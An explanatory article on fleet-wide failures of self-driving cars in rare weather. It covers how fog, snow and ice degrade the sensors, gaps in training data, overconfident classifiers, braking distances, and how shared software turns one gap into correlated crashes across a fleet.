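# Fleet-wide failure of self-driving cars in rare weather

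## What is a fleet-wide weather failure?

A fleet-wide weather failure occurs when many self-driving cars that run the same software mishandle the same weather. Suppose a company operates four hundred driverless taxis in one city, all on a single software version. That fleet size is realistic, since the robotaxi company Waymo runs hundreds of cars in San Francisco alone, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Now suppose freezing rain leaves a film of clear ice on the bridges in the company's city. The software's training data contain almost no ice, so the software classifies the bridges as merely wet and drives too fast for the tyres to stop the car.

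Each of these taxis would make the same mistake on the same bridge, even though nothing in them has broken, and several dozen may reach a bridge within the hour. The harm that morning could range from dented bumpers to many deaths, depending on the ice, how many cars are out, what they do once they start to slide, and how soon somebody takes them off the road.

### Who is driving, and within what limits

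An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits, without a human having to watch the road. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the task includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or scheduling the trip. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses nearly the same definition in its crash-reporting order and applies it to Levels 3 to 5 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation.

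Driver assistance is a system that steers and brakes while a human must supervise and stay ready to take over. It differs from self-driving more in who is responsible than in what the system can do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as able to drive an entire city trip, but it still counts as driver assistance because the person at the wheel has to watch throughout. The rules on such systems published in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, keep the driver responsible for the vehicle at all times. It is uncertain how much a supervising driver helps in bad weather. A driver may notice ice that the software missed, but may see no better than the cameras in fog. The US investigation of Tesla crashes in reduced visibility therefore raises a somewhat different question from Waymo's incidents on flooded roads, where nobody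 was at the wheel.

A system's operating limits, which standards call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, places and weather in which it has approval to drive. A company can include heavy rain or leave it out, and it can open in a city before deciding whether to include winter weather. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 while it was still testing its cars in snow, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Because weather changes, a taxi can begin a trip inside its limits and be outside them ten minutes later on the same road. Alternatively, the freezing rain may have been within the limits all along because the company wrongly believed that the software could handle it.

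The European Commission's rules distinguish functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without any system fault, such as a missed detection or a disturbance from fog, rain or sunlight. The four hundred taxis have an operational safety problem, since none of them has malfunctioned.

### From sensors to steering

Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical driving system as a sequence of modules. Sensors collect the raw data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate job for each of the company's three main sensors. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and supplies the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures the cameras. Localisation software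 matches these readings to a stored map to work out where the car is. Perception software then identifies objects, estimates their positions and speeds, and marks out the surface the car can drive on. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

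On the icy bridge, the error starts in perception and passes through the later modules, even though each of them may do its own job correctly. Perception labels the road wet, so prediction forecasts that the van ahead will brake as vans do on wet roads. Planning sets a following distance based on that forecast, and control eventually issues a braking command that the tyres cannot carry out.

Newer systems blur these divisions. In an end-to-end model, one neural network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, and engineers train the whole network together. Waymo's design is somewhere between an end-to-end model and a system of separate parts. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a large model whose parts are trained jointly but which still produces explicit objects and road features. Before the car follows a proposed path, a separate onboard validation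 layer checks it against physical constraints and traffic laws, among other things. This layer can block a path that conflicts with the system's information about the road, but it is less clear how it would help when that information is wrong. If the check relies on the same mistaken estimate that the tarmac is only wet, it will pass any path that would be safe on wet tarmac.

### What training leaves out

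Engineers produce most of this behaviour by training models on examples rather than writing it by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez divide the usual procedure for end-to-end systems into two phases. The first is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded traffic. The resulting system drives well in common situations but can struggle in rare ones, because the relevant examples are "sparse or absent in the dataset" and people respond inconsistently to unusual events. The second phase is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outcomes such as wider safety margins. In this phase, engineers concentrate on difficult cases that the fleet has recorded and add synthetic ones.

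Distribution shift is the engineering term for a gap between the data a model was trained on and the conditions it meets in use. For example, a car may meet freezing rain in a city where the training recordings contain none. A shift does not always cause a failure. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that large driving models handle novel situations better than earlier systems did because they train on a far wider range of driving. They include adverse weather among the conditions to which these models have learned to respond appropriately. Their argument is a reason to expect fewer gaps, but an operator cannot use it to identify the ones that remain.

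Experience on the road closes some of these gaps. Waymo describes a loop in which one model flags poor driving in the fleet's records, engineers generate better alternatives as training data, and a simulator tests the result before release. Because the loop starts from events that happened to a car, it helps little with weather the fleet has never encountered. Waymo (2026) acknowledged this limitation when it presented its world model, a generative model that produces simulated scenes that respond to the vehicle's actions. One stated purpose of the world model is to explore situations the fleet has never observed, including extreme weather.

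Once a version is ready, the operator copies it to the cars, commonly by over-the-air update, a software change sent by radio link without a workshop visit. If the version has a gap, all four hundred cars receive it, but the operator can send the repair the same way.

### The six links

For a gap of this kind to cause mass fatal crashes, six things must all hold:

1. The software mishandles the condition.
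2. Many vehicles run the same software.
3. Many of them meet the condition within a short time.
4. The vehicles do not recognise the danger.
5. Their response is to drive on, not to stop.
6. No one halts the fleet in time.

Breaking any one of these links prevents the disaster or shrinks it. If the software handles ice properly, there is no disaster. If the company has put the new version on only twenty cars, and the older version copes with ice, the flaw is just as serious but affects at most twenty cars. If ice forms on one bridge tonight and on another next month, there may eventually be just as many crashes, but the operator has a chance to learn from the first one.

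For the purposes of the chain, a vehicle recognises a danger only when detecting it leads the software to conclude that the car should not continue. Detection does not always lead to that conclusion. In the filing for its flooded-road recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described a car that detected potentially impassable flood water but continued at reduced speed. A vehicle that recognises a danger should seek a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, for when it cannot continue safely. Recognition and response are separate links because a car can also stop for a poor reason, for instance when its software mistakes dense spray for a solid object, and this keeps it off the ice just as well.

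On the day of the weather, people can prevent a fleet-wide failure only by halting the fleet, and they need warning to do it. On 23 November 2026, Waymo withdrew its Bay Area cars at 4 a.m. ahead of a forecast storm, the Los Angeles Times reported. In Atlanta in May, a Waymo car had stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service issued any warning, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Waiting for an official alert would have been too late for that car, though not necessarily for the rest of the fleet.

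The six links are related, so it would be a mistake to assign each a small probability and multiply them together. The lack of ice in the training data that causes the mishandling may also keep the car from recognising the danger. A sudden storm catches more cars and leaves the operator less time to act. However, the chain leaves out some conditions that a mass-casualty event would also need. People have to be in the cars or in front of them, and the cars have to be moving fast enough to kill.

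### Shared defect, simultaneous failure, mass casualties

Discussions of fleet risk often run together three things that need separate evidence.

A shared latent defect is a flaw that every vehicle in a group has, whether or not it has ever caused harm. In its filing to NHTSA for the flooded-road recall, Waymo estimated that all 3,791 vehicles had such a defect, though the event it described involved a single car with nobody inside. The recall figure is therefore the number of vehicles that could have failed in that way, not the number that did.

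Simultaneous failure means that many vehicles fail at about the same time. This has happened too, though the clearest cases did not involve weather. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred robotaxis of the Chinese company Baidu stopped abruptly in traffic in one city in April 2026, and that Waymo's cars halted in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut the year before. These events show that one cause can affect much of a fleet within a short period. They are weak evidence about mass crashes, because the cars stopped.

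Mass casualties are many people killed or badly hurt. There is no known case in which a driving system killed many people in one event by mishandling weather. Failures would not have to be simultaneous to cause a high toll. A defect that caused one fatal crash a month, in fog banks scattered across a continent, could over some years kill as many people as many crashes on a single morning. Slower failure would leave more time to find the cause, but people might also take longer to see that the crashes had the same cause.

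### Driving on and stopping in traffic

Failures can also be dangerous, where the car drives on into a condition it cannot handle, or disruptive, where it stops and obstructs other people. Waymo had both kinds in floods in the same year. *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (AccuWeather, 2026) reports that a car entered a flood in San Antonio in April and ended up in a creek, though nobody was hurt. In San Francisco in November, Waymo's cars drew complaints for blocking flooded intersections. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) describes them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through the water. That uncertainty is reasonable, because it is hard to tell from a bystander's video whether the software stopped a car or the water disabled it.

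Stopping is nearly always the better failure for the passenger, but its effect on other traffic depends on where the car stops. During the San Francisco power cut, some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to steer around them, KTVU reported. Regulators have not fully settled how to treat such stops. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, pointed out that the UN's draft rules neither required a report when a vehicle made its risk-reducing stop in an unsafe place nor defined an unsafe place, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

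The icy bridges show how one kind of failure can turn into the other. Suppose that all the taxis do recognise the ice and stop at once, some of them on the bridges. Stopping is cautious behaviour for each car, but the human drivers behind them have not noticed the ice and cannot brake on it, so they may hit the stopped taxis.

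## How does unusual weather defeat driving software?

In unusual weather, the sensors may return too little information, perception may misread it, planning may choose the wrong action, or the tyres may lack the grip to carry out a sound plan. One storm can cause several of these failures. Freezing rain leaves droplets on the camera, coats the road with a surface that rarely appears in the training data, and takes away the grip the car would need to recover from either problem.

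### What weather does to the sensors

Fog is the easiest condition to describe, because one number captures most of its effect. Fog droplets scatter light out of the straight path between an object and the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, which lays a grey veil over the scene. Both effects reduce contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. Contrast falls exponentially with distance:

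C = C0·exp(−σd)

Here C0 is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and σ is the extinction coefficient, roughly the fraction of light that the fog removes per metre. Visibility, V, is the distance at which contrast drops to about 5% of C0. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, V ≈ 3/σ.

In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the extinction coefficient σ is 0.06 per metre. A car 40 metres ahead keeps exp(−2.4), or about 9%, of its contrast in the camera image. A lidar pulse has to travel out and back through the fog, so if σ is the same for the laser as for daylight, only exp(−4.8), or about 0.8%, of the light remains.

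Comparing those two percentages does not show which sensor works better in fog, because a camera needs contrast, while a lidar needs only enough returning light to register a pulse. Suppose a lidar can just detect a car at 200 metres in clear air. The returning signal weakens with the square of the distance, so at 40 metres it is 25 times as strong as the lidar needs. The thicker fog leaves 0.8% of that signal, about a fifth of what the lidar needs, so the lidar misses the car. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 9% of the light survives the round trip, so the lidar receives more than twice the signal it needs and detects the car. On these assumptions, the thicker fog cuts the lidar's range from 200 metres to about 31.

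*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina et al., 2022) lists three effects of bad weather on lidar: a shorter maximum range, noisier distance measurements, and backscatter, in which pulses bounce off particles in the air and produce points where there is no object. Snow causes a lot of backscatter. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) filtered lidar recordings from winters in northern Michigan and found that snowflakes accounted for 9% of the points on average and 28% in the worst case. Snowflakes also hide whatever is behind them. Dust and the spray behind a lorry have similar effects.

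Radar is much less sensitive to fog and dust. Car radars use wavelengths of about four millimetres, several hundred times the width of a fog droplet, so the waves pass with little scattering. Raindrops are closer in size to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat, as does wet snow on the radar's cover. Radar's main drawback, in all weather, is that it returns few points per object and some of its echoes have bounced off walls or other vehicles.

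Low sun saturates part of the camera image and can hide a vehicle there. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) also lists wet roads, reflections from glass, icing on glass and dirty windscreens among the conditions that datasets are meant to cover.

Standing water causes problems for every sensor. A calm surface deflects the lidar's laser pulses away from the car and reflects the sky into the camera. The lidar may record a gap in the road or a phantom object beneath it. Even a sensor that locates the water's edge gives little indication of how deep the water is.

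Many of these faults affect only part of a sensor's view. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a water droplet that spoils one patch of the camera image and a blockage that empties one wedge of the lidar scan. The rest of the data may still be good. Software that can only trust a sensor completely or ignore it will handle such cases badly.

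### How much detection suffers

*Seeing Through Fog* (Bijelic and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to combine several kinds of sensor for weather that the training data lacked. Researchers can now compare many conditions within one dataset, such as K-Radar, which contains 58 driving sequences recorded in real weather with a camera, a lidar and a radar that also measures height. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) trained detectors on about 17,500 K-Radar samples and tested them on a similar number.

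The score is average precision for saloon cars, on a scale from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more real cars and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct if the predicted and true outlines, viewed from above, share at least half of their combined area. CRN and L4DR are existing detectors, and RAF is the method Park and colleagues propose.

| Detector and sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow | All weather |
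|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN: camera, radar | 39.9 | 66.3 | 40.0 | 32.4 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| CRN: camera, radar, lidar | 71.1 | 87.1 | 67.1 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 66.4 |
| L4DR: lidar, radar | 76.8 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 59.3 | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| L4DR with RAF: camera, radar, lidar | 82.0 | 93.9 | 82.6 | 63.0 | 60.4 | 82.0 |

The lidar-and-radar detector scored 23 points lower in heavy snow than in normal weather, a loss of about 30%. Its training data included bad weather, so the loss probably comes more from snow's effect on the sensors than from unfamiliarity.

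However, every detector in the table did better in fog than in normal weather. Fog cannot improve a camera or a lidar, so the foggy recordings presumably contain easier scenes, perhaps with fewer or nearer cars. The snowy recordings may contain harder scenes, so the 30% is only a rough guide to the effect of snow.

Yang and Bos ran into the same problem when they tested five lidar-only detectors on the Michigan recordings and a Canadian winter dataset. They sorted the frames by the amount of falling snow and found that detection improved as the snow got heavier. Filtering the snowflakes out of the Michigan data raised scores by 6.72% on average, which confirms that falling snow harms detection, but detection still improved in heavier snow. The cars in those frames were easier to detect because they returned more lidar points.

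Yang and Bos attribute the extra points mostly to snow lying on the cars. The snow makes a car bulkier, and its matt surface scatters light in all directions, whereas glossy paint can deflect a laser pulse away from the sensor. They compared heavy snow with light snow, not with clear weather, so their result does not mean that snow is harmless. The result also applies only to cars, so a detector could score very well on snow-covered cars in heavy snow and still miss a pedestrian in the same storm.

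### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with radar and lidar. Tesla's driver-assistance system stopped using radar in 2021, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The article quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, arguing that cameras and a neural network should be enough because humans drive with eyes and a brain, and that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). Jalopnik disagrees, arguing that radar is most useful when vision is impaired and that low-visibility conditions have "little effect on radar or lidar".

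People drive by sight, which is a good argument that cameras can suffice in ordinary conditions. The argument is weaker in fog, because human eyes lose contrast at the same rate as cameras. A camera-only car that matched a careful human driver would still have to slow down or stop when the human would.

Musk is right in principle that noise from a bad sensor can make a combined system worse. Park and colleagues measured this effect, but in their tests the sensor that made detection worse was the camera, which Tesla kept. Adding a camera to detectors that used lidar and radar lowered one detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and another's from 38.8 to 25.4 in sequences where snow, rain or fog covered the entire camera image.

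The damage also depended on how the software combined the sensors. Park and colleagues trained a network to estimate which parts of the image were reliable and suppress the rest. With this network, the two scores in those sequences returned to 59.0 and 38.4, almost exactly what they had been without the camera.

Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern in closed-loop tests, in which the software steers a simulated car and its decisions affect what it meets next. They ran 36 routes with artificial sensor faults such as lens flare, mud and false lidar returns. They scored the driving from 0 to 100, based on the distance completed minus penalties for infractions. With a damaged camera as its only sensor, the software scored 18.4. When they added an undamaged lidar and gave both sensors equal weight, it scored 14.7, but results varied by about six points between runs, so the difference may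 be chance. When the weights depended on the estimated reliability of each region, it scored 42.6. Tao and colleagues report no scores for undamaged sensors, so we can't tell much from their experiment about how far the faults lowered the score overall. But it is good evidence that an extra sensor can help a lot or not at all, depending on how the software combines the sensors' data.

*Radar2Plan* (2026) tested the choice of sensors more directly by giving driving planners camera data, radar data or both, and comparing their planned paths with the recorded ones. The test was open-loop, meaning the car never drove the planned path. Radar alone beat the camera alone in 19 of 20 comparisons on a dataset with six weather groups. The gaps were largest in heavy snow, where radar cut the average path error by 6.35 to 15.72 metres, depending on the planner. Camera and radar together cut it by 4.18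 to 14.53 metres, slightly less than radar alone, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that a blinded camera can worsen performance.

On a second dataset, recorded from lorries, radar outperformed the camera in every condition, including clear weather. Some of radar's advantage in these experiments is therefore unrelated to weather, and may partly reflect weak camera models.

Lidar helps in bad weather, but the weather also affects it, so the evidence is more mixed than Jalopnik's claim suggests. Adding lidar to the detector CRN raised its score by 31 points in normal weather but only 9 in heavy snow. For another detector, RobuRCDet, the gain was about 15 points in both.

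*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a driving policy in heavy simulated fog. With ordinary colour images, the policy completed 52.4% of routes in one virtual town and 48.2% in another. When a module added thermal information to the images, the same policy completed 96.5% and 93.8% without retraining. Since only the input changed, poor images must have caused many of the failures. The results come entirely from simulation, and the approach still needs to be tested with real thermal sensors.

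The measurements support using additional sensors in fog and snow, and the evidence is strongest for radar. None of these studies tested Tesla's production software, so they do not show how it would compare. More sensors might not help on the icy bridge, where the software may classify the surface as wet even if the camera and lidar both record it clearly.

### Why training data lack rare weather

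Public datasets of bad weather are small. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), which many studies of snow use, covers just over 20 kilometres of driving on three days in one region. DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs, has 1,000 images in total of fog, snow, rain and sandstorms, according to *WeatherRemover* (2026). ACDC, which was made for difficult conditions, has 4,006 images divided evenly between night, fog, rain and snow, according to *ICM* (2026). These categories are broad, so a thousand images of snow may include very little slush and no hail.

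Driving companies have far more data than this, but more data does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a kind of weather occurs in one of every 100,000 driving hours. A fleet that records a million hours will have about ten hours of it. If most of those hours come from a single storm in one city, the model trains on many views of the same few streets and learns little about how that weather looks elsewhere.

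Weather restrictions make the shortage worse. When Waymo withdrew its Bay Area cars ahead of the November storm, the cars also stopped recording the roads there. Withdrawing them was sensible for safety, but a fleet that doesn't drive in the worst weather will collect little data about it.

Engineers also need labels for what is in each recording, and bad weather makes these hard to produce. In thick fog, a person labeling the image may not see the car either. In snow, someone has to decide which lidar points are snowflakes. *LIORNet* (2026) notes that the Canadian dataset has no such labels. The Michigan recordings have labels that separate falling snow from snow on the ground, but they comprised only 1,828 scans when *LiSnowNet* (2022) described them, compared with 32,754 in the Canadian dataset.

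Some sensor data may be impossible to label correctly. According to Yang and Bos, if a snowflake is closer to a car than the lidar's measurement error, it is often impossible to tell which of the two reflected the pulse. Clear ice can look exactly like water, and the correct label may depend on the surface temperature or on whether a tyre slipped, which the image doesn't show.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) suggests how poorly a car detector can perform in weather missing from its training data. A detector trained on KITTI, a clear-weather dataset, scored 6.8 on real snow recordings from Canada. Adding snow recordings to the training data raised the score to 32.6, and training on snow recordings alone raised it to 47.9. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and the Canadian one has 32, which could account for some of the gap. But a detector trained on clear-weather data from nuScenes, whose lidar also has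 32 beams, scored only 5.9. The locations and lidar models still differed, so snow may not explain the whole gap.

Surprisingly, snow data alone gave better results than snow and clear-weather data together. Differences in equipment may again be responsible. Another possible explanation is that changes that improve the detector in one kind of weather, such as fog, may make it worse in another, such as snow. *AW-MoE* (2026) reports experiments in which training a single detector on mixed weather produced conflicting adjustments and unstable performance. If so, engineers cannot fix every weakness by adding recordings of the missing weather, and they need to check that each addition has not worsened performance in weather the detector already handled.

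### Confident errors

One might hope that a network would at least be uncertain about unfamiliar input. It often is, but its design does not guarantee this. Many classifiers give each category a raw score, z, and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose a road-surface classifier has three categories, and the icy bridge produces raw scores of 0 for dry, 4 for wet and 1 for snow. The formula gives wet a share of 94%. That share shows only that wet fits much better than dry or snow, not that the road is likely to be wet. The classifier has no category for ice, and the formula doesn't measure how much the image differs from the training images. Training adjusts the scores using only the examples the engineers have, so the scores on other inputs are a side effect of those adjustments.

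*GSRAIN* (2026) contains examples of both behaviours. It added simulated rain to images from two junctions and ran two object detectors on them. Confidence for a dark, distant car fell from 0.6–0.8 to about 0.4 as the rain increased, which is the desirable response. One detector misclassified a nearby truck as a car, and its confidence in that answer rose as the rain got heavier. These are single objects in artificial rain, so they show that the problem can happen but not how common it is.

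Planners can make the same kind of mistake. *The Constant Eye* (2026) altered driving images to look like heavy snow, heavy rain or dust, among other styles, and found that a baseline planner often gave high scores to unsafe paths. A low score might have prompted the car to slow down. Methods for detecting unfamiliar input are meant to provide that warning in another way.

Small perception errors can also grow as they pass through the later modules. Delecki and colleagues searched for the most likely disturbances that would make a lidar-based system fail. In one case, removing 15 points from the front of a vehicle caused the detector to get the vehicle's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees. The prediction module then forecast that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. Because the search targeted failures, such cases are more common in its results than they would be on the road.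 Still, a snowstorm degrades a lidar scan much more than the loss of 15 points does.

### Seeing the hazard and choosing wrongly

Planning can fail even when the car detects a hazard correctly. A Waymo car, for example, detected flood water and drove in anyway. The planner needs a rule, or enough examples, to connect the hazard with the right action. This is difficult for water because driving through a shallow puddle is normal, and a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless. Recordings of human drivers include many puddles but probably very few drivers turning back from a flood.

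Some new driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions about them in words. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested whether these models base their answers about weather on the weather in the image. At night, models tended to answer yes to questions such as whether to use headlights or reduce speed. Yes is usually correct at night, so a model can score well without using the weather in the image. When researchers changed the weather in an image and asked again, one model, InternVL3, changed its answer for fewer than a third of the image pairs. A model that answers this way may recommend caution in most storms but not in sudden fog on a bright day.

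*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested a related system, Alpamayo R1, which plans a path from camera images and writes a short explanation of it. The study ran the system on 1,996 recorded scenarios, first with clean images and then with artificial disturbances. Dense fog, with a visibility of about 100 metres, increased the average distance between the planned and recorded paths only from 2.00 to 2.09 metres. But the fog moved the planned path by more than 5 metres in 47.3% of the scenarios and changed the explanation in 33.8%.

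If the measure combines all 64 points of the path, as its formula implies, 5 metres corresponds to a shift of only about 0.6 metres at a typical point. The system was also sensitive to trivial changes, since faint image noise moved 18.8% of the plans by the same amount. Fog still had an effect beyond this, but it didn't show up in the average, presumably because some plans moved closer to the recorded path while others moved away.

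Across all the disturbances, plans moved by 21.8 metres on average when the written explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it did not. On the same reading of the formula, the larger figure is about 2.7 metres per point, most of a lane's width. In an example from Priyadershi and Frtunikj, an explanation about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead becomes one about keeping to the lane because the road is clear. This example involves a loss of perception, however, and the explanation may not describe how the network produced the path.

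The experiment was open-loop, so nothing collided, but *GSRAIN* also includes a closed-loop test of UniAD, an end-to-end system that plans from camera images. In one scenario, another car cut in 10 metres ahead while both cars were travelling at 5 metres per second. UniAD avoided a collision in clear weather and in light rain of 1.2 millimetres per hour, but collided at 8.5 and 12 millimetres per hour. It generally drove faster during the critical seconds in the rainy scenes than in clear weather. In a second scenario, with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, it braked later in the rain but did not collide.

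The test produced only one result for each condition, and UniAD had come within 0.11 seconds of a collision even in clear weather, so any slight disturbance might have caused the crash. It is also hard to tell whether perception or planning failed, since a single network does both. The test does show that fairly ordinary heavy rain can turn a near miss into a collision.

### Braking without grip

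Suppose the first three stages have gone well, and the car brakes hard for an obstacle. Its braking distance is

d = v²/(2μg)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the friction coefficient, which describes the grip between tyre and road. The formula sets the car's energy of motion equal to the work that friction does in stopping it. The car's mass cancels out, so a heavier car needs the same distance as a light one.

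At 40 miles per hour, or 17.9 metres per second, a car on dry tarmac with a friction coefficient of 0.7 stops in about 23 metres. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 163 metres. Both figures leave out reaction time. If the car starts braking half a second after an obstacle appears, it travels another 9 metres.

If the taxi that has classified an icy bridge as merely wet plans for a grip of 0.7 and starts to brake 23 metres from a stopped van, it will slow only from about 40 to 37 miles per hour before the collision. A better camera view of the van or a more accurate forecast of its movements would not prevent this, because the software had already set too high a speed before the bridge.

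Fog reduces the same margin by shortening the distance at which the car detects obstacles. The lidar in the earlier example could detect a car at 31 metres in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. At 40 miles per hour, with a half-second delay, a car needs 32 metres to stop on dry tarmac. It would therefore hit a stationary car at low speed, even if the software made no mistake after detection.

In both cases the remedy is to drive more slowly. At 15 miles per hour, the taxi could stop on the ice in the 23 metres it had allowed. But the software has to choose that speed before the car reaches the bridge, and grip is hard to measure in advance. A car can estimate grip from wheel slip when it brakes, accelerates or turns, but cruising gently on wet tarmac gives it little information about the surface under its wheels and none about the ice ahead. It has to infer the danger from other signs, such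 as the air temperature, the forecast, or a warning from a vehicle that has already slid.

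## Why does shared software turn one gap into many crashes?

Cars that run the same software have the same gaps, so their crashes tend to fall in the same storms. A fleet that has had no trouble for years can therefore have dozens of crashes in one morning. Sharing software does not make a gap more dangerous for any one car. A taxi that mistakes ice for water is equally likely to slide on the bridge whether or not four hundred others have the same software.

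### The same average, a wider spread

Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road in every storm, and each has a 1% chance of crashing, averaged over all storms. If N is the number of cars and p is that chance, the expected number of crashes per storm is Np = 10. This holds whether or not the cars share software, because averages add up even when the events are related. The variance, which measures how far individual storms stray from the average, does depend on how the crashes are related:

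Var = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes for any two cars. It is 0 if a crash by one car makes a crash by another no more likely, and 1 if the cars either all crash or all get through. The term Np(1−p) is the variance when ρ is 0. The bracket accounts for the correlation between pairs of cars. Each car is paired with 999 others, so even a small correlation has a large effect. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

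| Correlation ρ | Average crashes per storm | Standard deviation | A pattern of storms that gives this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | Every storm is equally dangerous and causes about 10 crashes |
| 0.05 | 10 | 22 | Five storms in six cause no crashes, and the sixth causes about 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 99 | Ninety-nine storms in a hundred cause no crashes, and in the other all 1,000 cars crash |

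The formula is a standard one in credit risk, where the question is how many borrowers will default together. Notes on loan defaults from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, derive the correlation by letting the chance of default vary at random and treating the borrowers as independent once that chance is fixed. For cars, the varying quantity is the chance of a crash in a particular storm, p̃, and the correlation is

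ρ = Var(p̃) / [p(1−p)]

ρ measures how much storms differ in how dangerous they are to the fleet. If every storm were equally dangerous, ρ would be zero even with the same code in every car. Shared software raises ρ by making the danger uneven, since the whole fleet is safe in storms the software handles and at risk in a storm that falls in its gap.

When crashes are correlated, a bigger fleet does little to reduce the variation in the share of cars that crash. With no correlation, the standard deviation of that share is 0.3 percentage points in a fleet of 1,000 and 0.03 in a fleet of 100,000. With ρ at 0.05, it is 2.2 percentage points in both. The HKUST notes explain that as the number of borrowers grows, their individual luck averages out but the variation in p̃ remains. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that a flaw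 in the shared model of a fleet of financial AI agents is a common shock, which does not average out as more agents are added.

ρ matters for two practical reasons, even though it has little effect on the total number of crashes over many decades. First, a city's ambulances and hospitals may be able to handle ten crashes in each of six storms but not sixty in one morning. Second, correlated failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In the pattern with ρ at 0.05, there is a 58% chance that the first three storms cause no crashes, even though the long-run average is 10 per storm. If crashes were independent with the same average, the first storm would almost certainly cause some, and the operator would discover the problem then.

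The value of p is also fixed in the formula, but sharing software may change it. A company with one version can spend its whole testing budget on that version, which should make each car safer. A fleet with a high ρ and a low p could easily have fewer crashes than one with a low ρ and a high p.

### Why identical cars do not all crash

Two computers that run the same code on the same input should give nearly the same output, but two cars never get quite the same input. One taxi reaches the icy bridge behind a slow lorry, at 15 miles per hour, and stops without difficulty. Another arrives at 40 miles per hour and slides, but hits nothing because the road ahead is empty. A third has worn tyres, or a droplet on its camera that hides the van in front. Perhaps only one of the three crashes, although all of them have the same gap.

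In the Alpamayo R1 tests, too, the same simulated fog moved some planned paths much further than others. A real fleet's correlation should therefore be well below 1, but the 0.05 in the table is only an assumption. The true value would depend on how many situations the gap covers. Software that drives too fast on all ice will crash many more cars than software that misreads one unusual kind of ice on one kind of bridge.

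Engineers who study software reliability call such a gap a failure region, the set of inputs on which a program fails. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that a system's inputs usually change gradually, so once they enter a failure region they tend to stay there for a while. One of their examples is a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after driving conditions suddenly change. They consider a single system over time, but the idea also applies to a fleet. A car that drives into a fog bank stays in the failure region for minutes, and fifty other cars may be in the same fog bank at the same time.

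### The minutes before the fleet stops

The variance formula treats a storm as a single event. In practice the crashes happen one after another, and the total depends on when somebody stops the cars:

crashes before the halt = encounters per minute × chance of a crash per encounter × minutes until the fleet stops

Suppose cars in the fleet cross icy bridges 10 times a minute, and each crossing has a 2% chance of a crash. The expected number of crashes is 10 × 0.02 × 45 = 9 if the fleet keeps driving for 45 minutes, and 1 if it stops after 5 minutes. The 2% is the chance in this particular storm, which may be far higher than the average over all storms.

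Five minutes is a demanding target because it is measured from when the first car reaches the ice, which may be well before any car crashes. In that time, the operator has to notice the problem, decide to act, send the command and get each car to a safe place. At these rates, there is a 36% chance that no car will have crashed after five minutes. An operator that waits for a crash and then takes five minutes to stop the fleet should expect about two crashes in total, including the first.

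A larger fleet encounters the hazard more often. Four times as many cars on the same roads would cross the bridges 40 times a minute and have the same 9 crashes in just over 11 minutes. An operator that expands its fleet without getting faster at stopping it is therefore accepting larger bursts of crashes.

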